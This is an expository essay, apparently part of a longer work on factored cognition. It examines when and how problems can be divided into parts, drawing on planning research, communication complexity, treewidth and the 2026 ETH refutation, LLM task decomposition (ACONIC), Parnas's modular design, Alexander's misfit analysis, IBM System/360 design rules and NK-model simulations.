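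The downward refinement property guarantees only that a filled-in plan exists, so it does not help the planner choose well. For that, the planner needs at least a rough idea of what each abstract step will take to carry out. Holte, Zimmer and MacDonald reach a related conclusion about a widely studied family of methods in *When does Changing Representation Improve Problem-Solving Performance*. A single number, which they call the expansion factor, is critical both to whether the new representation speeds up the search and to whether the solutions become exponentially longer.

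Subgoals can also slow a planner down without making its plans longer. When Koehler and Hoffmann gave their planner the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, their program ordered the subgoals correctly, with the largest disc first. The plans were the same as before, but the time for seven discs rose from 69 seconds to 2,340. Koehler and Hoffmann could not explain the slowdown. A different planner, working on the same subproblems for three discs, took about a quarter of a second instead of eight seconds. Whether a division helps can evidently depend on which planner solves the pieces, so general advice about how to divide a problem is hard to trust without testing it.

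### When nobody knows the subgoals yet

The blocks, the cube and the tyres all come with a clear goal and a complete list of permitted moves, but many problems that people care about do not. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Simon used the example of an architect designing a house. The client gives the architect neither a test for when the design is finished nor a list of subproblems. The architect starts with something broad, such as a rough floor plan, and thinks of further requirements while working on it. Choosing the heating, for instance, may raise a new question about the walls.

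Simon argued that there is no sharp boundary between ill-structured and well-structured problems. At any moment an architect is usually working on a fairly well-defined piece, and the problem as a whole acquires its structure along the way. This is encouraging for factored cognition, because each piece may be small enough for one solver. But Simon also warned that someone who concentrates on one piece at a time can neglect how the pieces affect each other, and may later undo a decision after forgetting the reasons for it.

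A solver can work like the architect only if it sees some answers before writing all its subquestions. Ought's design allows this, since the solver can ask one subquestion, read the reply and then decide what to ask next. Asking in sequence takes longer, but it lets the solver add subproblems along the way. Writing the whole list at once is safe for a problem like long multiplication, whose pieces are known from the start.

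In the blocks problem, a solver who asks "How do I get B onto C?" gets a correct answer that makes the next subquestion harder. Asking "How do I get B onto C and leave A free to move?" avoids this, because the helper must then move C to the table first. The extra condition adds only a few words to the interface, but the solver must already have noticed that the two subgoals interfere in order to write it.

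If the solver cannot foresee interference between subgoals, it can ask for a range of acceptable answers instead of a single choice. A helper asked about flights to Sydney could return every flight within the budget, and another solver could later rule out those that land after the last train. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* treats this as a trade-off and recommends plans that commit to as much as possible while most problems remain trivially serializable. Leaving choices open makes it less likely that one part will spoil another, but helpers have to send longer answers, which someone then has to read.

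## How much must the parts tell each other?

Harth used the length of a helper's answer to decide what counts as a subproblem. Suppose a chess player has two helpers. One thinks about the position for an hour and forms dozens of impressions of different moves, which nobody could summarise briefly. The other examines a single move, bishop to e5, and reports "Be5 is terrible". In Harth's account, only the second helper solved a subproblem, because everything the player needs from that work fits into three words.

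Short answers matter because they let each part use the others' results without dealing with the work behind them. Harth imagines a program of 900,000 lines that divides cleanly into three equal parts. A team writing one part has to deal with its own 300,000 lines and two short descriptions of how the other parts connect to it, so its job is hardly harder than writing a separate program of that length. Harth admits that real programs seldom divide so well, and that somebody has to find the division first.

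A commenter on Harth's essay objected that some sensible divisions have long answers. In the commenter's example, two solvers each compute a string of a million 0s and 1s, and the strings are combined using XOR, which writes a 1 wherever they differ. Both answers are very long, yet combining them is trivial. Harth replied that each solver could instead produce half of the final string, which would make each answer half as long. But each solver would then need half of both original strings, and if computing half of a string takes as much effort as computing all of it, each would do all the work that the two had previously shared.

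The commenter proposed judging a division by the total work it takes, including writing the subquestions, reading the answers and any work that several solvers repeat. By this standard, a solver who thinks for an hour and writes everything down for the next one has also divided the problem, but inefficiently and with some loss of reliability, because the next solver has only the note. Total work seems a better measure than message length, though it is harder to calculate in advance. Mathematicians can sometimes prove how short a message can be.

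### What fits into a short message

Andrew Yao founded communication complexity, the study of this question, in 1979. In Yao's model, two people each hold a string of $n$ bits and want to answer a question about both strings. They can think for as long as they like, and the model measures only how many bits they send each other.

Suppose two people each have a copy of a million-bit document and want to know whether the copies are identical. To be certain, they have to exchange about a million bits. If they exchanged fewer, there would be more possible documents than possible conversations, so for some two different documents, $x$ and $y$, they would have the same conversation whether both held $x$ or both held $y$. They would also have that conversation if one held $x$ and the other held $y$, and would wrongly conclude that the copies matched.

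If they can accept a tiny risk of error, 80 bits are enough. One person treats their document as a number, divides it by a random prime below $2^{40}$, and sends the prime and the remainder. The other person divides their own document by the same prime and compares remainders. Identical documents always give the same remainder. Different documents give the same remainder only if the prime divides the difference between them. A difference of a million bits has fewer than a million prime factors, and there are about 41 billion primes below $2^{40}$, so the chance of a mistake is less than one in 40,000.

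Suppose instead that each person holds a set chosen from the same $n$ items, and they want to know whether the sets overlap. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that they must exchange on the order of $n$ bits, even if they are allowed to be wrong a third of the time. A remainder depends on every digit of a document, so almost any difference shows up in it. But two large sets may have only one item in common, and a short summary of a set has to leave out most of its items, any of which could be the shared one.

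The contract whose page 90 cancels a right granted on page 4 is a problem of this kind. One solver can list the rights that the first half grants, the other can list the rights that the second half cancels, and together they must determine whether the lists overlap. If there are 10,000 possible rights and both lists are long, no summary much shorter than 10,000 bits is safe. An ordinary contract is easier. If its first half grants only 20 rights, naming them takes 280 bits, and the second solver can check each one. The proof is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that every search for an overlap requires a long summary.

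Ought's pointers don't remove this limit, because whoever answers the question still has to open the list of rights, and whatever they read has then passed from one part to the other. But pointers can divide the reading among many solvers. A hundred solvers could each take 100 of the 10,000 rights, look them up in both lists and reply yes or no. Each answer is then one bit long, although the solvers together still read just as much. Dividing the work by right gives a narrower interface than dividing it by page, but somebody first has to turn the pages into two lists in the same order.

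### Boundaries in a network of choices

Most problems involve more than two choices, and computer scientists often describe such problems as constraint networks. Each choice is a variable with a list of possible values, and a line connects two variables if a constraint involves both. A separator is a set of variables whose removal breaks the network into pieces with no lines between them.

In the holiday example, the start date separates the flight from the hotel. Instead of fixing the date in advance and perhaps choosing a bad one, two solvers can each report their best price for every date:

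| Start date | Cheapest flight | Cheapest hotel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | £200 | £400 | £600 |
| 8 June | £120 | £700 | £820 |
| 15 June | £300 | £350 | £650 |

The best start date is 1 June, which neither solver would have picked alone. Nobody could have found it if each solver had returned only a first choice.

The message across a separator is therefore a table with one entry for each state of the boundary. The flight solver's table has three entries, even if the solver compared thousands of itineraries. The table grows exponentially with the number of variables in the boundary, because $s$ variables with $d$ values each have $d^s$ joint states. If each variable has ten values, a boundary of one variable needs ten entries, which a person could use in 15 minutes, but a boundary of five needs 100,000, which is too many.

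There is no general way to shorten these tables. Each half of a problem allows some set of boundary states, and the whole has a solution only if the two sets overlap. If each half can be an arbitrary puzzle, this is the overlap problem that Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger studied, with $d^s$ possible items. In the worst case, the solvers then have to exchange on the order of $d^s$ bits.

A solver often has to divide a network many times, and treewidth measures how well this can go. The solver puts the variables into overlapping groups, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Every constraint must fit inside some bag, and the bags that contain any given variable must be connected to each other in the tree. The treewidth $w$ is the size of the largest bag minus one, for the arrangement that makes the largest bag as small as possible. Solving the problem bag by bag then takes about

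$$n \times d^{\,w+1}$$

steps for $n$ variables with $d$ values each.

If ten variables with ten values each form a chain, where each variable constrains only the next, the bags are the nine neighbouring pairs. Each pair has 100 combinations, so the solver has 900 to check. If the ends of the chain are joined to form a ring, the solver has to keep the first variable in every bag, which gives eight bags of three variables and 8,000 combinations. If all ten variables constrain each other, a single bag must hold them all, and it has ten billion combinations. A chain of a thousand variables has only 99,900. Treewidth thus measures how many variables a solver must consider together, which affects the amount of checking far more than the total number of variables does.

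Many networks have no small separators. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026), Fabio Dias and Yvens Lima describe a puzzle with 100 switches and a list of rules about them. If the switches formed two teams of 50 and no rule mentioned both teams, a solver could try $2 \times 2^{50}$ settings instead of $2^{100}$. But they point out that in a random puzzle, a large share of the rules connect the two teams however one divides the switches. They also cite proofs that treewidth in random networks grows in proportion to the number of variables, once there are enough connections for one giant cluster to form. These results parallel Simon's remark that vanishingly few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable.

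Real networks are not random, and their tables may be shorter than $d^s$. If a hotel charges one rate on weekdays and another at weekends, its solver needs two lines rather than seven to cover a week of start dates. In *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth*, Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues (2026) work out how much this can save in a broad class of optimisation problems that allow a separate penalty for each value of each variable. If values that play essentially the same role are grouped together, then in the hard cases the $d$ in the running time shrinks to the number of groups. Under a standard assumption about computation, it can't shrink further.

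Finding the best arrangement of bags is hard. *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* (Bonnet, 2024) proves that even estimating treewidth to within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it for every network unless P equals NP. Programs use rules of thumb that usually find a decent arrangement, but they need the network as input, and a research question doesn't come with one.

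### Returning a short menu

Treewidth can also make a problem look much harder to divide than it is. In 1998 Richard Watson, Gregory Hornby and Jordan Pollack designed a test problem, the hierarchical if-and-only-if function, which scores strings of 0s and 1s. A string of eight digits gets one point for each digit, two points for each of its four pairs whose digits match, four points for each half whose digits all match, and eight points if the whole string matches.

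The best strings are 00000000 and 11111111, with 32 points each. A solver who has only the left half finds two equally good answers, 0000 and 1111, worth 12 points each, and so does a solver who has only the right half. If each returns one answer at random, there is an even chance that the halves will differ and the combined string will score 24. Repairing 00001111 is awkward, because changing one digit lowers the score to 18, and the score rises only if the solver changes all four digits of one half together.

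The solvers can avoid the problem by returning both answers. Whoever combines the halves tests four combinations, finds that two of them score 32, and passes those two on. The list never grows beyond two answers, however long the string is. A string of 128 digits takes 127 joins with four tests each, or 508 tests in all, compared with $2^{128}$ possible strings.

The halves are strongly coupled, since agreement between them is worth a quarter of the maximum score for eight digits. One rule connects every digit to every other, so the treewidth is the maximum possible. Yet the interface is only two lines long. Watson and Pollack later argued that parts can be good modules even when the links between them are strong, which relaxes Simon's condition in a way that suits factored cognition. Parts may influence each other strongly, as long as each has only a few answers that could turn out to be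 best.

A solver can often write such a menu in ordinary language. Someone who has read half of a contract might reply that it allows early termination if no later clause cancels section 4, and otherwise only after two years. This reply has two entries and can be correct whatever the other half contains. But the solver must know which outside facts could matter, and a part with a thousand possible best answers would need a thousand entries.

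### Dividing language-model tasks by treewidth

*An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACONIC, a method that uses treewidth to divide tasks for language models. ACONIC turns a task into a constraint network, computes the bags, and shows the model the constraints of one bag at a time. In the paper's introductory example, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob is free only in the afternoon, while Charlie is also free in the morning, so booking Charlie for the afternoon leaves no time for Bob.

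Zhou and colleagues tested ACONIC on SAT-Bench, a set of stories that each conceal a logic puzzle. The model assigns true or false to the puzzle's variables over several rounds. In the baseline, the model saw all the puzzle's conditions in every round and reasoned step by step. With ACONIC, it saw only the conditions in the bag that contained a condition it had just broken. The share of puzzles solved rose from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B, and from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which attempted half of the puzzles. When they plotted the results by treewidth and number of bags, solved and unsolved puzzles fell in different regions, and ACONIC moved the border towards harder puzzles.

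Some of this gain may have little to do with treewidth. Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the most promising, solved 34.8% of the puzzles with Llama, almost as many as ACONIC. But it used far more text, as a smaller comparison shows:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21.95% | 24,179 |
| Generic divide-and-conquer | 21.95% | 129,201 |
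| Tree of Thoughts | 26.82% | 209,976 |
| ACONIC | 29.27% | 19,247 |

These percentages are consistent with a sample of 41 puzzles. If that was the sample size, ACONIC solved only one more puzzle than Tree of Thoughts. The difference in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) is much more convincing. The result for generic divide-and-conquer is also much more convincing. That method ignored the network, used five times as much text as step-by-step reasoning, and solved no more puzzles.

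Zhou and colleagues also tested ACONIC on Spider, a benchmark in which a model turns an English question into a database query. Here the network consists of the database's tables and the links between them, and the hard part is joining the right tables. A question about singers and concerts, for instance, may need a third table that records who sang where. ACONIC gave the model a few neighbouring tables at a time, along with the partial query so far. Its accuracy was 56.1%, against 50.7% for Tree of Thoughts, and it did better at all four levels of difficulty.

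Both models are old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The test was also easier than factored cognition would be, because the same model kept its partial answer from round to round and the program flagged any condition it had broken, like the clicking dials on Simon's safe. Zhou and colleagues point out that an ordinary constraint solver could do the SAT-Bench puzzles directly and that simple path-finding would handle the database joins. They also doubt that many practical tasks can be written out completely as constraints, because questions are ambiguous and some of the context is vague. The experiment is good evidence that dividing a task along its real dependencies helps when a program can list them.

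### What the 2026 refutation changes

The computation needed to solve a network bag by bag grows exponentially with treewidth. Several theorems imply that no cleverer method could avoid this, but each assumes that some other problem is hard, and in October 2026 a popular assumption turned out to be false.

This was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting $n$ on/off switches to satisfy rules that mention at most three switches each. ETH held that the time needed must grow at least like $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI published an algorithm that takes

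$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, apart from a much smaller factor, and this grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for any such $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model had found. By late November there was a simpler proof, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported.

OpenAI's main method can split puzzles that have no small separators. Dias and Lima explain it with a dial that gradually rewires the rules. At position 0, the puzzle is unchanged. As the dial turns, a rule that depended on one switch comes to depend on another, and at some positions the altered puzzle splits into teams whose solutions are easy to count. The number of solutions changes along a smooth curve, so the algorithm can use the easy positions to trace the curve back to 0.

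Their small example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Turning the dial to position $T$ replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of switches 2 and 3, and the number of solutions becomes $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into parts with three solutions and one solution, for a count of 3. The slope there is −2, so following the line back to $T = 0$ gives 5, the correct count for the original puzzle. Larger puzzles never split completely, so each team has to report a few summaries, such as how many of its switches are on. The algorithm goes through every combination of these summaries, so communication between the parts adds work even with this method.

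Nobody will divide an actual problem this way. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables (switches) and clauses (rules), and no computer could store such a puzzle. Dias and Lima found that, for puzzles with only a few rules per switch, the proof guarantees no saving over trying every setting until the number of switches and rules takes more than a billion binary digits to write down.

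In *Can You Beat Treewidth?* (2010), Dániel Marx assumed ETH and proved that the exponent in the running time must grow almost in proportion to treewidth, whatever family of networks one considers. Now that ETH has been refuted, his proof no longer supports that conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. As Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false.

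*Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth are Probably Optimal* (Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh, 2011) showed that even small improvements to the standard methods are impossible under the strong form of ETH. For colouring a network with $q$ colours, for example, nobody could replace $q^w$ with $(q - \varepsilon)^w$ for any positive $\varepsilon$. The strong form fails together with ETH. But the paper's abstract assumes only that no algorithm does substantially better than $2^n$ when rules can be of any length, and the new algorithms require rules of limited length. Greilhuber and colleagues confirm that many of these treewidth results hold under this broader assumption, which nobody has refuted.

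Martin Grohe proved in 2007 that, when each constraint involves a limited number of variables, bounded treewidth is essentially the only property of a network's shape that guarantees an efficient solution. His proof assumes that FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, this means that any algorithm for finding $k$ mutually connected points in a large network has a running time in which the network's size is raised to a power that grows with $k$. ETH implies this assumption, but the assumption could be true even if ETH is false, so the theorem doesn't depend on ETH.

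*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses the same assumption to recover many results that had relied on ETH. Under a mild technical condition, it again rules out running times whose exponent grows more slowly than treewidth for several standard problems, including finding a large set of points with no connections between them. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) relies instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture that the new algorithms don't contradict. Its results are slightly weaker, because ETH ruled out exponents smaller than $w$ by any growing factor, while the older conjecture rules out only those at most $w^{1-\varepsilon}$.

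*Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) derives new running times from a measure related to treewidth. The algorithms that refuted ETH also beat seventeen of these times. Others remain unbeaten, including those for a broad family of optimisation problems whose constraints each involve two variables.

The limits on communication hold without any assumption of this kind. In Yao's model, the two people can already compute for as long as they like, so a faster algorithm would not shorten the messages they have to send.

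## How do engineers decide where to divide a design?

A program can look for a good way to divide a network of choices only after somebody has written the network down, but engineers usually have to divide a design before they know what depends on what. In 1972 the software engineer David Parnas showed that the most obvious approach, giving each step of the work to a different team, can turn out badly.

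### Two ways to divide one program

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a program that makes a KWIC (keyword in context) index. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. "The Old Man" also appears as "Old Man The" and "Man The Old", so a reader can look it up under any of its words.

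The step-based design has a module for each stage. One reads the lines into memory, one builds an index of the shifts, one sorts the index and one prints it. A fifth module runs the others in order. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program roughly like this.

In the decision-based design, each module hides one decision from the others. Only the line storage module depends on how the computer stores the lines. Any other module that needs, say, the third character of the second word of line 7 calls a function that returns it. Likewise, nothing outside the circular shift module depends on whether it stores the shifts or computes them on request.

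Parnas listed five decisions that somebody might later want to change, and considered which modules a programmer would have to rewrite:

| Decision that changes | Step-based design | Decision-based design |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | 1 module | 1 module |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | all 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | all 5 | 1 |
| Storing an index of the shifts, not the shifts themselves | 3 | 1 |
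| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | at least 2 | 1 |

In the step-based design, the interface is a set of shared tables. The programmers have to agree on the layout of these tables before they can work separately, and changing the layout later affects everyone who uses the tables. In the decision-based design, the interface is mostly a list of function names and the values each function takes, which the programmers can agree on much more quickly.

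Parnas pointed out that the two designs could produce exactly the same running program. They differ in what each programmer has to know, which is also what matters in factored cognition.

This is a worked example, not an experiment. Parnas chose the five changes, did not time anyone making them, and admitted that a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two. The decision-based design is also slow, because it calls a function for every character. Parnas wanted tools that would merge the modules in the finished program. Solvers who exchange written questions have no such tool, so a division that needs thousands of tiny requests would not suit them.

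Parnas concluded that designers should list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and design each module to hide one of them from the other modules. He thought it was almost always a mistake to start from a flowchart instead. Applying his method to factored cognition means writing a subquestion for each uncertain decision, and wording it so that the answer has the same form whatever the helper decides.

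Suppose a team is estimating how many electric cars will be on a country's roads in 2035. If they divide the work by step, one solver gathers the figures, another cleans them, a third does the calculation and a fourth writes it up. All four may have to redo some of their work if the scrappage records turn out to be unreliable and the team has to use insurance data. If they instead divide the work by decision, one solver estimates how many electric cars people will buy each year, and another estimates what share of cars is still in use after a given number of years. The second solver could then switch to insurance data without affecting anyone else's work.

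A question can also be more specific than necessary. Parnas admitted that he had specified the order in which the shift module should supply the shifts, although no other module needed to know it. That requirement ruled out a version that produced the shifts in alphabetical order and left nothing to sort.

### Grouping requirements by their conflicts

Parnas let the designer judge which decisions to hide. The architect Christopher Alexander had earlier tried to calculate where to divide a design. In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), he began by listing everything that might go wrong between a building and the people using it, such as a kitchen that is hard to clean or a lack of parking. Two of these "misfits" are linked if changing how the designer handles one can affect the other. The designer then looks for groups of misfits with many links inside each group and few between groups.

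Gabriel (2023), in *Dawning Insights in Early Christopher Alexander*, retells the thought experiment behind this method. Each misfit is represented by a light that is on while the misfit remains. Every second, each light that is on has a 50% chance of going off, and each light that is off has a 50% chance of coming on if it is connected to one that is on. The design is finished when all the lights are off.

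If 100 lights start lit and have no connections, they take about eight seconds on average to all go dark. If every light is connected to every other, all 100 must go dark in the same second, which takes an average of $2^{100}$ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. If the lights are divided into ten separate groups of ten, with every light connected to all the others in its group, they take about 50 minutes.

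Two separate groups of ten lights take about 26 minutes to go dark, but a single link between them raises this to about 42 hours, because whichever group is still lit usually relights the other within seconds. If all 20 lights were linked to each other, they would take 12 days. The links between the rooms in Simon's building were weak, but Alexander gave every link in the worked example the same strength, so the method counts the links that a division cuts without weighting them by importance.

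Alexander compared the number of links a division cuts with the number that a random division into groups of the same sizes would cut on average. Suppose there are $P$ pairs of requirements, $L$ of them linked, and a division separates $C$ pairs and cuts $X$ links. The measure is then

$$R = \frac{PX - LC}{\sqrt{C\,(P - C)}}$$

and lower values are better. For example, take six requirements that form two triangles joined by one link. Dividing them between the triangles gives $(15 \times 1 - 7 \times 9)/\sqrt{9 \times 6}$, or about −6.5. Splitting off a single corner with two links gives only −0.7.

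The main example was the redesign of an Indian village of about 600 people, with 141 requirements and about 1,400 links. Alexander's book divided these into four large groups and twelve smaller ones. Gabriel tried to reproduce this division with several modern methods and new versions of Alexander's programs, but none succeeded. The published data contain 50 links recorded in only one direction, but errors don't seem to fully explain the failure. When Gabriel ran a version of the original program 100 times on one of the four large groups, it produced 70 different divisions. All of them had the same score for the first split, slightly better than Alexander's. Gabriel also found that the best first split of the whole village did not lead to the best splits at the next level.

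Alexander soon noticed some of these problems. A report on later versions of the program acknowledged that repeatedly splitting a problem in two leads to mistakes and that the most natural groups often overlap. The 1965 essay "A City is Not a Tree" rejected dividing a complex design into separate branches, and in 1971 Alexander called the mathematical method unnecessary for finding independent parts. The bags used to measure treewidth overlap for a similar reason. A requirement that belongs to two groups has to be in both solvers' contexts, and somebody has to make sure they treat it consistently.

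The method also needs a list of links before it can start. The design theorist Philip Steadman calls this paradoxical, because a designer can hardly judge what will fit badly without already having a form in mind. Engineers still record such links, often in a table called a design structure matrix, but they have to get them from people who know the product.

### Fixing a shared decision first

Some decisions affect every part of a design, so no module can hide them. In the electric-car example, both solvers need to know whether plug-in hybrids count. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School studied such decisions in *Design Rules* (2000). In their account, someone settles these decisions in advance as design rules, and the designers of each part can then experiment freely as long as they obey the rules.

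Baldwin and Clark's main example is the IBM System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. From 1952 to 1962, IBM had produced seven families of computers that were incompatible with one another (History of Information, *Origins of the IBM System/360*). As a result, according to Baldwin and Clark, each new system "had to be designed from the ground up" (quoted in Harvard Gazette, *The impact of modularity on the computer industry*, 2000).

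In 1961 IBM set up a task force called SPREAD to plan a replacement for its existing computers. According to the Computer History Museum, the plan's central idea was that every model, from the smallest to the largest, would run the same programs and use the same tapes, disks and printers. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) lists a standard channel interface to the central processing units among the system's innovations. With a shared interface, the designers of a printer don't have to know which processor it will serve. For example, engineers with five processors and 40 devices would only have to make 45 machines meet the standard, instead of making 200 combinations compatible.

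Standard interfaces also let people combine the best parts from different designs. Suppose three teams each design a machine with five parts, and the quality of each part varies independently along a bell curve. A buyer who can combine the best version of each part gains, on average, $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.2) times as much over a typical machine as a buyer who must choose the best whole machine. This works only if the buyer can judge each part separately.

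Creating the rules has a cost too. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) estimate the value of a modular system by adding up the value of the freedom to experiment in each module and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. For IBM, creating the architecture also put its existing products at risk. According to IBM's own history, the new family could effectively have killed them off, and not everyone thought this was worth it.

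Another drawback is that designers must make the shared decision before they know what the parts will need. A history from the University of Auckland explains that compatibility and conservative technology left each model of the 360 open to competition from more efficient machines. IBM had to introduce some incompatible versions. It had planned to replace the 360 later with a completely different architecture, but the 360 was so successful that IBM's mainframes had to stay compatible with it for decades.

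### Too many pieces or too few

Engineers can't easily test a wrong division on a real product, because they would have to build the product several times. Researchers have instead used simulations based on the NK model of the biologist Stuart Kauffman. It has $N$ choices, each either 0 or 1, and the value of each choice depends on its own setting and on the settings of $K$ others. The computer draws each possible value at random between 0 and 1, and the performance of the whole design is the average:

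$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(a_i,\ \text{settings of } K \text{ others})$$

If $K = 0$, no choice depends on any other, so separate solvers can each improve one choice and together reach the best design. If every choice depends on all the others, changing one choice redraws the value of every choice at random. A design is then a local peak if it beats all $N$ designs that differ from it by one choice. The probability of this is $1/(N+1)$, so with 12 two-way choices about 315 of the 4,096 designs are local peaks. A solver that makes one change at a time would get stuck at any of them.

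Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, replaced Kauffman's random dependencies with a nearly decomposable pattern. Their model had 30 choices in five groups of six, with many dependencies within each group and few between groups. The simulated designers did not know the groups, and divided the choices into anywhere from one to 30 modules. In each period, every module's team considered changing one choice at random, and made the change if it improved the team's own module. All the teams did this at once.

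Averaged over 100 simulations, the results after 100 periods were:

| Number of modules | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 |
| 5 (the true number) | 0.680 |
| 30 | between 0.565 and 0.575 |

Designs with three or six modules did about as well as those with five, but designs with 10, 15 or 30 did significantly worse. The single-module design was slow because it tried only one change per period, but it kept improving and reached 0.685 after 1,000 periods. With 30 modules, performance went up and down and hardly improved after the tenth period.

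This happens because each team responds to a situation that the other teams are changing at the same time. In the holiday example, suppose the flight solver has chosen 1 June and the hotel solver has chosen 8 June. If each switches to the other's date, they still disagree, and they could keep swapping forever.

Ethiraj and Levinthal describe Intel's Itanium chip, which had a team of as many as 500 people. Separate groups designed the modules, and when an engineer first put them together in 1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Later, speeding up the signals in one module kept disrupting the others, so one change could affect the work of several hundred people.

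Ethiraj and Levinthal advise designers who are unsure to make the modules too large rather than too small. They found one exception, when firms improve their designs only by copying modules from each other. Small modules then do better, because replacing a large module changes many choices at once, including good ones. When firms also made their own changes, overly small modules again did worse. Each missing module lowered performance by 0.0059, and each extra one lowered it by 0.0075. The difference is modest, but a designer can overshoot the true number of modules by 25 and undershoot it by only four.

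This advice has an important limitation for factored cognition, where a solver with 15 minutes and a short context may judge a large piece badly or be unable to read it at all. In the simulation, a team with all 30 choices can judge a change as accurately as a team with one, so a large module's only drawback is that it takes more time. The simulation is good evidence that cutting strong links is harmful, but it doesn't show how large a piece a limited solver should get.

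### How a division can hide the best answer

Teams can avoid going round in circles by testing each change against the whole design, but then they may get stuck. Marengo and Dosi (2005), in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, studied searches of this kind, in which a solver may change only the choices in its own block and keeps a change only if the whole design doesn't get worse. They illustrate the problem with three choices, whose eight possible settings rank from best to worst:

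| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 100 | 010 | 110 | 011 | 001 | 000 | 111 | 101 |

If each solver controls one choice, they get stuck at 010, because all three changes (to 110, 000 or 011) make the design worse. Reaching 100 from there requires changing the first two choices together. If one solver controls both of these choices and another controls the third, they can reach 100 from any starting point.

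For some problems, only a single solver who controls every choice is certain to find the best design. Marengo and Dosi proved this with a case in which the best and second-best designs differ in every choice, so anyone who reaches the second-best design can improve it only by changing everything at once. They also generated random NK problems with 12 choices and found that even a small $K$ usually left no useful division that was sure to lead to the best design, because a few dependencies scattered across the whole problem were enough to rule one out.

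They then compared twelve solvers with one choice each to one solver with all twelve choices, on problems that could not be divided without losing this guarantee. In a typical run, the twelve solvers were well ahead for the first 180 attempts but soon got permanently stuck. The single solver found the best design, but only after more than 3,000 attempts. Reducing the largest block by one choice roughly halves the expected search time, so dividing a design into small blocks can still be worthwhile if a good answer is enough.

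These searches keep only one design at a time, so they are more likely to get stuck. Solvers who return a short list of options can sometimes find a best design that such a search would miss, as in Watson, Hornby and Pollack's matching-digits problem.

Marengo and Dosi's simulations also seem to contradict Parnas, who expected good divisions to make change easier, but the two views are compatible. A division protects solvers from the changes its designer anticipated, and Parnas considered changes to one decision at a time. When the simulations frequently re-ranked all the possible designs at once, simulated organisations that did not divide the problem took over, even if the problem was fully decomposable. Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2007) similarly found that modular search is inefficient in the long run when the environment is highly volatile.

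### When the links change

A good division can stop working when the links between components change. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish between what a firm knows about a product's components and what it knows about how they fit together. A company that makes ceiling fans, for example, might have one group for motors and another for blades, which meet regularly to discuss the issues that have mattered in the past. A small portable fan uses much the same components, but its size and weight create new links between them. The two groups may keep discussing the old issues and miss the new links.

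Henderson and Clark tested this idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer to make computer chips. They collected data on every product development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Four waves of innovation changed how the aligners' components fitted together, and each time a new entrant took the lead from the established firms.

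The earliest photolithography machines pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask. The proximity aligner of 1973 held them slightly apart. This small change kept the same basic technology, but light spreads as it crosses the gap, so the mechanism that set the gap now affected how sharp the pattern was.

They chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of such changes, so the study shows that the problem can be serious but doesn't show how common it is. They also describe a carmaker that began using a thinner, stronger steel. Its engineers designed a bonnet by their usual methods, and the bonnet resonated with the engine's vibrations. Those methods had always worked with ordinary steel, though no one knew quite why.

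Anyone who reuses a list of subquestions faces the same risk. A list that worked for a hundred ordinary contracts might have no question about a new kind of clause that links two sections. Even if every solver answered correctly, their answers wouldn't show that a question was missing.

### Can design rules make a problem divisible?

Engineers can design a product so that it divides well, but people usually can't change how the parts of a given problem depend on each other. IBM could choose almost any reasonable interface and make it the standard, because many different interfaces would have worked. But if page 90 of a contract affects the meaning of page 4, a reader can't remove that dependence by deciding to treat the pages separately.

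This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Engineers can't choose everything either, as the Itanium team discovered when its modules would not fit on the chip. Parnas's two designs could also result in the same program, so some of the difficulty of dividing a task comes from how people divide it, even when the result is fixed.

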